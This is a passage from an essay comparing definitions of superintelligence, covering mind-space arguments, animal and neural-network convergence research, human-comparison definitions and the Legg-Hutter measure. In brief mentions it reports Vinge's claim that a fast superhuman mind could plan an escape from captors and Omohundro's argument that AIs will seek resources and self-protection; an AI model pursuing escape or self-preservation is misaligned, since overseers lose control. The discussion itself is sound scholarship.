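He also argues that there must be a smallest mind, because any set of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. He suggests looking for it among universal Turing machines, simple devices that can run any program. One of them needs only 22 instructions. This suggestion hardly fits his description of a mind as an intelligence with knowledge of its environment, because a universal machine with no program contains no such knowledge. He thinks there is no largest mind, unless the laws of physics set a limit.

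Yampolskiy proposes measuring a design's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A 1 followed by a billion zeros has a very short description, while a billion random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. A large mind can therefore have a simple design. No algorithm can calculate this measure for every string, and Rice's theorem implies that none can sort all programs into minds and non-minds by what they do. Yampolskiy suggests giving each program a time limit, which would make the sorting possible but miss any mind that took longer to show its intelligence.

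Yampolskiy concludes that some minds are beyond human understanding. This may well be true, though his argument doesn't establish it. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds have more, so by the pigeonhole principle a person can't have a separate state for each state of such a mind. But understanding something doesn't require a separate state for each of its states. A mileage counter with enough digits has more states than any brain, and a child who can count understands it completely. The child also meets the standard Yampolskiy gives elsewhere in the paper, that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy.

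### Which programs anyone will build

The main objection to both arguments is that nobody picks a mind at random from all possible programs, so what matters is which minds people are likely to build. Similarly, nearly all strings of a million letters are gibberish, but knowing how many there are doesn't help a publisher predict next year's novels.

A little probability makes the point. Suppose each new system does X with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all N systems do X is

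p^N

If *p* is 0.999 and engineers build a thousand systems, the chance is about 37%. The number of possible programs doesn't affect this figure. Real systems also share data and methods, so they aren't independent and are more likely to behave alike. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's warning about "all minds", but it does mean that the size of the space is not evidence that the next machine will be strange.

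Someone who shares his outlook can reply that training doesn't single out one design. Developers adjust a network until it does well on the examples and tests they have, and many different networks would do equally well. A test with a billion yes-or-no questions has 2^1,000,000,000 possible answer sheets. On average, 2^999,000,000,000 of the trillion-bit designs would produce each answer sheet, and an examiner couldn't tell those designs apart.

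That count is also inflated, because reordering the units in a layer of a network changes the stored numbers without changing what the network does. Still, the reply is right that passing the same tests doesn't guarantee having the same mind. Counting can't determine how different the minds that pass will be, so researchers have to compare minds that exist.

### Ravens, apes and cuttlefish

Evolution has produced capable animals on branches that separated long ago. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people deal with time, the line that led to corvids split from the mammals about 320 million years ago, and the cephalopod line split from the vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. If these animals evolved similar minds, the demands of life on Earth may allow only a few kinds of mind.

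In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens nine physical and six social tasks adapted from tests for apes and children. In one task, an experimenter shook one of two cups, and the raven had to infer from a rattle or silence which cup held the peanut. In another, a person struggled to open a cup, and the raven had to work out which cup the person wanted.

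The ravens had their full range of skills at four months old. They scored much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, causality, social learning, communication and tasks grouped under "theory of mind", but had difficulty with some other tasks. The sample was small, with four pairs of siblings, and one bird stopped taking part. Pika and colleagues caution that some tasks test only a first step towards an ability. For example, a bird can look where a person is looking without having any idea what that person thinks.

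The animals with these scores have very different brains. The mammalian cortex has six layers, and the corresponding part of a bird's brain isn't layered in that way, although its cells may have a somewhat similar arrangement. Perching birds, which include ravens, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size.

Cuttlefish are more distant still. The biologist Alexandra Schnell offered six young cuttlefish a choice between a mediocre snack now and a favourite one later. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they waited for 50 to 130 seconds, and that the most patient were also the best at learning. In MPR News' *Why cuttlefish are smarter than we thought* (2021), Schnell says that rats, chickens and pigeons wait several seconds, while chimpanzees, crows and parrots wait up to several minutes. Cuttlefish also seem to remember where and in what circumstances they learned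 something, although they have no hippocampus, the part of the brain that supports such memories in mammals.

Many researchers think that primates and corvids became clever by keeping track of companions and rivals. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, however, describes cephalopods as mostly solitary and short-lived, so a complex social life can't be the only route to flexible behaviour.

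Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that finding similar abilities in different species shows minds converging. Psychologists started with abilities from human psychology, such as planning and self-control, and then found them to varying degrees in other species. Barton and Barrett point out that people call crows "feathered apes" but never ask whether humans are wingless crows or bony octopuses. They also reject the idea that thinking is a separate process between seeing and acting that could work equally well in different bodies. Much of the primate brain that researchers label as cognitive also handles vision, so animals with different senses and limbs may differ throughout their thinking.

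I think this objection limits the evidence without cancelling it.

A test designed for children can show that ravens share an ability with children, but not that they have abilities children lack. The comparisons do support the claim that very different brains can reach similar scores on the same problems. In Sloman's terms, animals on separate evolutionary branches fill similar niches with different designs. But all of these animals are built from neurons and had to find food and avoid predators, so they are a poor guide to machines that do neither.

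### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can look inside neural networks and compare their designs directly. A network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called a representation. The lists in two networks differ in length and meaning, but researchers can still compare which photographs each network treats as similar.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, training data or purpose. For each item *i*, they found the *k* items nearest to it in network A and the *k* nearest in network B, and counted the overlap:

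score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours of *i*) / k

A score of 1 means that the two networks share every neighbour. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. With *k* = 10, that is 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is weak agreement or strong agreement plus noise.

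They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would keep a large network from finding a needlessly peculiar one. This directly answers the point that many designs pass the same tests, because it implies that training strongly favours a few of them.

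Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* comes to equal

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring together and c is a constant. If storms and umbrellas appear together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4 plus the constant. When every event produces exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

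### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that large networks look alike partly because they are large. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the lists even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and measured the similarity that remained. If *s* is the real score and τ is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

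(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this adjustment lowered the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities, and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

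The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that applying the correction to the best match across layers can erase a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected similarity still rose with model size. They consider it an open question whether the whole pattern converges.

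In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) examined how detailed the agreement between networks is. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may match a car to the same neighbour because the collection contains few other cars. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, the score held steady.

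Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale of the comparison, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree about the scale but think a shared representation should match at fine scales too. Their best evidence is that pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Networks with different kinds of input mostly share broad categories, though those with the same kind can match on details.

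Better models may not close the gap. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models did not follow the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, although the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models agree in a broader way, in the network of shortest links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the earlier one.

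*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but admits that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation between two models doesn't establish that either represents reality. A more ordinary possibility is that the models are converging on the human record of the world, since most of them learned from pictures people chose to take and text people chose to write. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

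### Comparisons with people and brains

Some of the evidence suggests that networks are close to humans as well as to each other. Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, with similar colours close together. They also cite studies in which activity in vision networks resembles activity in the brain, and one in which the training data strongly affected the resemblance.

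*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a sharper test. If brains and networks both approach the same model of reality, then whatever makes networks more like each other, such as greater size and competence, should also make them more like brains. A positive result would fit this hypothesis, but it could also mean that networks resemble brains because they learn from the human record, since a larger model also learns more from what people have written. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether a capable system still resembled a brain if it had learned from sensors and experiments, with little human text or labelling.

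### Similar representations, behaviour and goals

Two systems can represent a problem in the same way and still give different answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models. They compared the models' internal representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found an average similarity of 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer became detectable and 0.274 in the layers after. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics.

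Networks with random, untrained settings scored 0.864 with each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score needn't reflect anything a model has learned. Usama and Chang used the uncorrected measure, which Gröger and colleagues showed is inflated in wide networks, so the absolute numbers are unreliable. The drop between early and late layers is harder to dismiss because it occurs within the same models. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which systems behaved alike although their internal representations didn't match.

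Evidence that two networks have similar representations would be convincing only if the similarity exceeded both shuffled and untrained baselines and held at fine scales. Researchers can also try stitching, in which they feed the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a simple translation step. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible at that point.

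Judging whether two models behave similarly requires comparing their errors as well as their scores. If each model answers 70% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they will match on 58% by chance. Only a higher rate of agreement, on problems neither has seen before, is a sign that they work alike.

Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that a system can have any combination of intelligence and goals. For example, reversing how a chess program rates positions makes it use the same skill to look for ways to lose. The thesis is about what is possible, and a particular training method might still produce similar goals every time. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that intelligent machines with many different goals will still try to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both are useful for almost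 any goal.

None of the convergence studies above measured goals, and a high score on shared neighbours is no evidence about them. To find out whether two systems have the same goals, researchers need situations in which different goals lead to different actions. For example, a chess program that aims for checkmate and one that aims to capture as many pieces as possible may play the same moves for most of a game, because capturing pieces usually helps to win. They would choose different moves in a position where the only winning move gives up the queen.

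## Definitions that compare AI with humans

Most people who define superintelligence compare what a machine can do with what humans can do, regardless of how the machine works inside. Since 1965, they have gone from comparing the machine with one clever individual to comparing it with a research field of tens of thousands of people. They have been slower to specify by how much the machine must outperform the humans, and even slower to specify which tools the humans may use.

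### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good wrote the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with the cleverest individual across all intellectual activities. Good gave no measure of how much better "far" means.

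Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

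Good's argument doesn't require a machine that meets his whole definition, since one that surpassed everyone at designing machines could start the process even if it wrote poor novels. But the machine would also have to do the work of a whole team, which the definition doesn't require, because computers are designed by teams. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the number of engineers behind a new chip at about 400. Someone defending Good would probably answer that the machine's owners could run 400 copies of it.

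In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguishes two ways a machine could surpass humans. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster. Vinge argues that even this kind of machine could not be kept safely locked up. If your captors thought a million times more slowly than you, each hour of their time would give you about 114 years to plan your escape. "Strong superhumanity" is more than extra speed, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. As an illustration, he doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. An engineer could measure the margin for weak superhumanity as a ratio of speeds, but nobody has a comparable measure for the strong kind.

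Bostrom's 1998 definition covers any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a machine that only calculates well doesn't qualify. He leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community don't count, although they do things no individual can. Bostrom argues that they aren't intellects and are much worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he requires that an intellect greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains of interest. This better-known wording is vaguer about which humans the intellect must outperform, because it no longer mentions the best brains.

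Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates three levels. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If I is a measure of intelligence, the condition is

I(AI++) − I(best human) ≥ I(best human) − I(mouse)

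The size of this margin depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the best human 100. AI++ then begins at 199. On a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means a tenfold increase, the mouse scores 0, the human 2, and AI++ begins at 4, which is 10,000 on the first scale. Both scales rank the mouse, the human and AI++ in the same order, but the second puts the threshold for AI++ about fifty times higher. Chalmers acknowledges that someone might deny that any such measure exists, and he assumes one to keep the argument simple.

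Chalmers also stipulates that speed alone doesn't add to intelligence. Vinge would call a human-like mind running a million times faster weakly superhuman, but by Chalmers's definition it isn't even AI+ unless it is better than us in some other way.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is a detailed simulation of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In a 2009 piece for Edge, he wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one.

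A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population and our present means of communication. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Companies and research communities also combine many minds, but they fall far short of this standard.

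A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual illustration is the difference between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees' neurons aren't much slower than ours, and chimpanzees can live in groups, but they couldn't prove a theorem however many of them worked together.

Some people suspect that the quality of thinking comes down to speed and the number of thinkers. One argument for this is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program. Bostrom's 1998 paper includes a low estimate that matching a brain takes about 10^14 operations a second. At one operation every ten seconds, a person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of such a machine's thinking, but a fast enough person with enough paper could write down whatever the machine would have produced. However, somebody has to supply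 the program, and the person following it may have no idea what the symbols mean, so the superior thinking would be in the program rather than in the person.

Numbers can replace quality when each person has some chance of success. Suppose each researcher has a probability *q* of solving a problem in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N researchers solves it within T years is

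1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

If *q*, the chance that one researcher solves a problem in a year, is one in 100,000, then 30,000 researchers working for ten years have about a 95% chance of solving it, but if *q* is zero, adding researchers doesn't help. A dog's chance of solving an equation is presumably zero. The central question is whether there are problems that humans likewise have no chance of solving, and it is hard to see how we could list them.

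The group also has to recognise the right answer when one of its members finds it. This is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and much harder for a work of art. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He thinks that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three could achieve the same things in the long run, but that a quality superintelligence could do some things directly that the others couldn't. This seems right, though there may be fewer such things than the chimpanzee example suggests. Much of science and engineering consists of steps that people can take and check one at a time, and in that work a faster mind or a large group of minds would look very much like a smarter one.

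### Percentile levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) replaces words like "far" and "much" with the percentages described earlier, which run from competent (better than half of people) to superhuman (better than everyone). A lower grade, emerging, covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. The percentages refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that translates Korean is compared with people who can translate Korean. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and one that outperforms everyone counts as ASI.

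Percentiles avoid the problem with Chalmers's mouse comparison because they only require ranking. But the scale stops at 100%, so a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion gets the same grade as one that wins even when it starts without a rook. This limitation now matters in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleague Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Nobody could write such a limit in percentiles because every step it covers is above the top of the scale.

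The grades also give odd results in small fields. If a disease has only 80 specialists, a machine that outperforms 79 of them is ahead of 98.75%, just short of the 99% needed for virtuoso. The machine therefore goes straight from expert to superhuman when it overtakes the last specialist. When nobody can do a task at all, any success puts a machine ahead of everyone. This would apply to the conversations with animals that Morris and colleagues imagine an ASI having.

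Even a modest percentile can be hard to reach on every task when the range of tasks is wide. If ten skills were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Real abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but hardly anyone is an expert in surgery, tax law, Korean and bridge design. A machine at expert level in every field would have a wider range than any human has ever had, even if it didn't surpass the best human in any one field.

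### DeepMind's ten-year research field

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and revised in November, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues would count that last machine as an intermediate kind of superintelligence. Their main definition is much more demanding and requires an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, the competent grade of Morris and colleagues, and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

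They define a group's performance as the best that well-coordinated people from the entire human population could achieve, either through one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size. This removes Bostrom's difficulty about conversation, because the group can send its best talker when the task is to talk to somebody.

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of expert-level people who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. They compare such a group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also do the same tasks in a tenth of the time or less. Against a group of 30,000, it would have to improve on 300,000 person-years of work within one year. The definition sets no limit on the machine's size, and one ASI may consist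 of millions of copies working in parallel.

Genewein and colleagues have the human group start from the technology of 2010 because people with better tools and education can do more, so the bar would otherwise rise as technology improved. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and having it do the task, and no machine could ever be superior to them. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting from 2010 technology couldn't build an ASI within ten years.

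Even with a fixed starting date, the wording leaves unclear whether the imaginary experts may invent tools as they go or must keep to the computers of 2010. Between 2010 and 2020, researchers trying to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence went from poor predictions to AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts many shapes very accurately. They built new software and used chips that didn't exist in 2010. If the experts may also invent tools, they might end up with something like AlphaFold, and an ASI would have to beat that. If they must use 2010 computers, the standard is far lower.

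The speed condition also has exceptions. A study of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, however clever the scientist. A very good model of the body might make some such studies unnecessary, and the wording "virtually all tasks" allows the rest to be exceptions.

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an ASI is a system that does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition could be much harder to meet, because people might go on improving an AI's results long after it had surpassed them. They also think it is misleading, because even if humans could add nothing to the machine's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. For example, an architect's program might design a flawless kitchen, but the family would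 still have to say whether they like to cook together.

### Altman's proposal

In Kantrowitz's interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (December 2025), Altman had made a proposal similar to the rejected one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage. Altman regretted that nobody had defined AGI properly, and suggested agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence. He proposed defining superintelligence as a system that can do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI".

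Altman uses three jobs as the task range, so he doesn't have to list thousands of tasks. A president, for example, has to negotiate, judge character, absorb technical advice and handle emergencies. But performance in these jobs is hard to score. Voters disagree about whether past presidents did well, and a company's share price can rise under a poor chief executive. A president's success also depends partly on people accepting his or her authority, and they might refuse to accept a machine's authority however capable it was.

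Altman's proposal compares the system with the best person helped by AI, so it depends heavily on which AI that person has. Suppose a president has the same system as an adviser and approves everything it recommends. The president then does as well as the system would alone, so the system can never do "a better job" than the best person using it. Altman's condition can be met only if the person has a weaker AI, or if approving every recommendation doesn't count as doing the job. The definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected avoids this problem because it requires the system only to match the comparator, not outperform it.

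*Sam Altman Interview Analysis* (2025), a summary on a personal blog, reports that Altman compared the change with the history of chess. Humans first played against machines, then worked with them, and in a final stage the machine works alone and the human only interferes. Correspondence chess, where players use engines and many games are drawn, may be close to that stage. It is harder to say when a president would be interfering, because a president who overrules an AI may have a different goal, while in chess the human and the machine share the goal of winning.

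In early 2026 Altman described a different threshold, reached when a chief executive, a president or a Nobel-winning scientist can't do the job without relying heavily on AI (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He said this didn't mean there would be an AI president, because a person still has to take responsibility for the decisions. He expects this reliance because no human chief executive can attend every meeting, talk to every customer and be an expert in every field.

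This threshold is much lower. Most accountants couldn't do their jobs today without spreadsheets, but spreadsheets aren't superintelligent. The threshold measures how much a job has changed, not whether a company's software is more intelligent than its chief executive, though the change may matter more to the company.

### Which tools the humans may use

The table puts the main definitions side by side. For Morris and colleagues, it gives the top grade.

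| Definition | Comparator | Task range | Margin | Humans' time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest individual | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not specified |
| Vinge, 1993 (weak) | A human mind | Whatever that mind can do | A ratio of speeds | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not specified |
| Chalmers, 2010 (AI++) | The most intelligent human | Intelligence overall | The gap between that human and a mouse | Not specified |
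| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Depends on the task |
| Altman, 2025 | The best person | Three leadership jobs | Any | Help from AI |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | A better result in a tenth of the time | Ten years, technology of 2010 |

A definition that compares AI with humans is ambiguous if it doesn't specify which tools the humans can use. This was already a problem in 1993, when Vinge remarked that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence. Whether a machine with the same score was superhuman would have depended on whether the human it was compared with had a workstation.

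If a definition compares AI with humans who always have the latest tools, the standard rises as the tools improve. A company might release a system in January that outperforms everyone, including people who use the best earlier software. By June, those people have the new system as a tool and can do at least as well as it does, so it is no longer superhuman even though it hasn't changed. Limiting the humans to the tools of a fixed date prevents this, but the comparison becomes less relevant over time. Outperforming engineers who had only slide rules would not be impressive now, and by 2060 the experts of 2010 may seem just as poorly equipped.

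Morris and colleagues think the right choice depends on the task. For a self-driving car, they prefer a comparison with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers it would replace. This makes sense for deciding whether to use a machine. For tracking progress over decades, the fixed date works better, because a system that does better than an earlier one on the same tasks can't score worse just because people's tools have improved.

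### What counts as virtually all tasks

Good's definition allows no exceptions because it covers all intellectual activities. Bostrom's "practically every field" and DeepMind's "virtually all tasks" allow some, but don't limit how many or how important they can be. A machine required to outperform people on 99% of 1,000 tasks can fail to do so on ten. Those ten might all be minor, or they might include something important, such as noticing that somebody is lying.

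*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a fixed list of tasks, grouped into families such as web use or software work, with a passing score for each family. A system's generality starts from the share of families it passes. Suppose there are ten families and a system fails only physical work, so it passes 90%. If the examiner splits physical work into five families, such as cooking and plumbing, the same system passes nine out of fourteen, or 64%. A list makes the claim testable, but the result depends heavily on how the tasks are grouped.

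His scale has ten dimensions, including planning, memory and cooperation with others. To put a raw result *r* on one of them, Chojecki chooses a strong baseline L and a target U, which might be the performance of a team of experts, and calculates

score = (r − L) / (U − L), kept between 0 and 1

If the baseline is 20 and an expert team gets 80, a machine with a raw score of 50 is rated 0.5, and machines with raw scores of 80 and 200 are both rated 1. Like the percentile levels, this scale shows whether a machine has caught up with the experts but not how far it has passed them. Chojecki separately measures how quickly a system improves itself, and treats superintelligence as something a system eventually reaches if it improves itself fast enough.

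Others reply that no list is necessary. Genewein and colleagues deliberately keep their definitions coarse. They base their idea of general intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, an average over all computable tasks that gives simpler tasks more weight. They argue that on such a continuum, the exact position of the threshold matters less than a clear gap between AGI and ASI. They add that anyone who finds this range of tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, makes a similar point with chess. Nobody can say exactly when machines began to play at human level, but they had clearly reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

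The chess comparison is convincing for a machine that is far ahead of humans at everything, but less helpful for one with a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Chess skill is close to a single ability, so a program that keeps improving must eventually pass the champion. A general system could improve for years at what it already does well and still fail the same few tasks. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect progress to be uneven. Two people could agree about every test result for an uneven system and still disagree about whether it was an ASI, because one of them cared more about the tasks it failed.

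### One expert or a whole organisation

The machine in the earlier example outperforms every aircraft engineer but not a whole firm. If it were also far ahead of every individual at all intellectual tasks, it would be ultraintelligent under Good's definition and a superintelligence under Bostrom's 1998 definition. It would fall short of DeepMind's standard if there were many tasks like aircraft design, where a large organisation still does better. More testing wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether to compare the machine with individuals or with organisations.

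Those who prefer the individual comparator can reply that the difference wouldn't last. In his piece for Edge, Bostrom pointed out that artificial intellects are easy to copy and that each copy starts with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the capacity to run one such machine would grow into the capacity to run 30,000 in about four and a half years. The copies could also work without sleep and pass on what they learn faster than people can.

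How well this works depends on whether the copies behave like a research field. The calculation about 30,000 researchers assumed that each had an independent chance of success. Identical copies have the same training and may have the same blind spots, so if one overlooks an idea, the other 29,999 may overlook it too. Their owners could train them on different material or assign them different methods. The owners would also need to coordinate the copies to match DeepMind's definition, which describes tens of thousands of experts who are already well coordinated. Few real research fields are.

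## Definitions built on a universal measure of intelligence

To avoid comparing machines with people, some researchers define superintelligence on a scale that doesn't mention humans. A person has a position on this scale like any other system, and a superintelligence has a much higher one. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known scale of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from the definition of intelligence that Seth borrows from them, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of it mathematically.

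### From a sentence to a formula

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything it deals with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning 1 for a correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and an agent that keeps count of the results will switch to guessing two.

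An agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there. This total depends on when the counting stops. Suppose a hasty agent soon earns 0.9 a turn, while an explorer averages 0.2 a turn for 80 turns and then earns 1 a turn. After 100 turns the hasty agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

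Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. An examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

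To measure simplicity they use an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K (the length of its shortest program, in bits). Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is the sum, over all environments μ, of weight times value:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

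A complex environment isn't always a difficult one. A simulated city with a million inhabitants would need a long program, but if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did, even the simplest agent would score perfectly. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns complexity.

### Two agents in three environments

A toy example with two agents shows how the sum works. One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last move and which actions have earned rewards. The other is a chess program that presses buttons at random when it isn't playing chess. The program lengths are far too short to be realistic, and they depend on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language in which the programs are written. Machine B has the rules of chess built in as a single command, so a program for chess takes few bits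 on it.

| Environment | Learner's value | Chess program's value | Length and weight on machine A | Length and weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| Alternate left and right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Win at chess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 2 bits, 1/4 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.33, and the chess program scores about 0.22. On machine B, the learner scores about 0.11 and the chess program about 0.30. The scores differ between the machines only because the weights differ.

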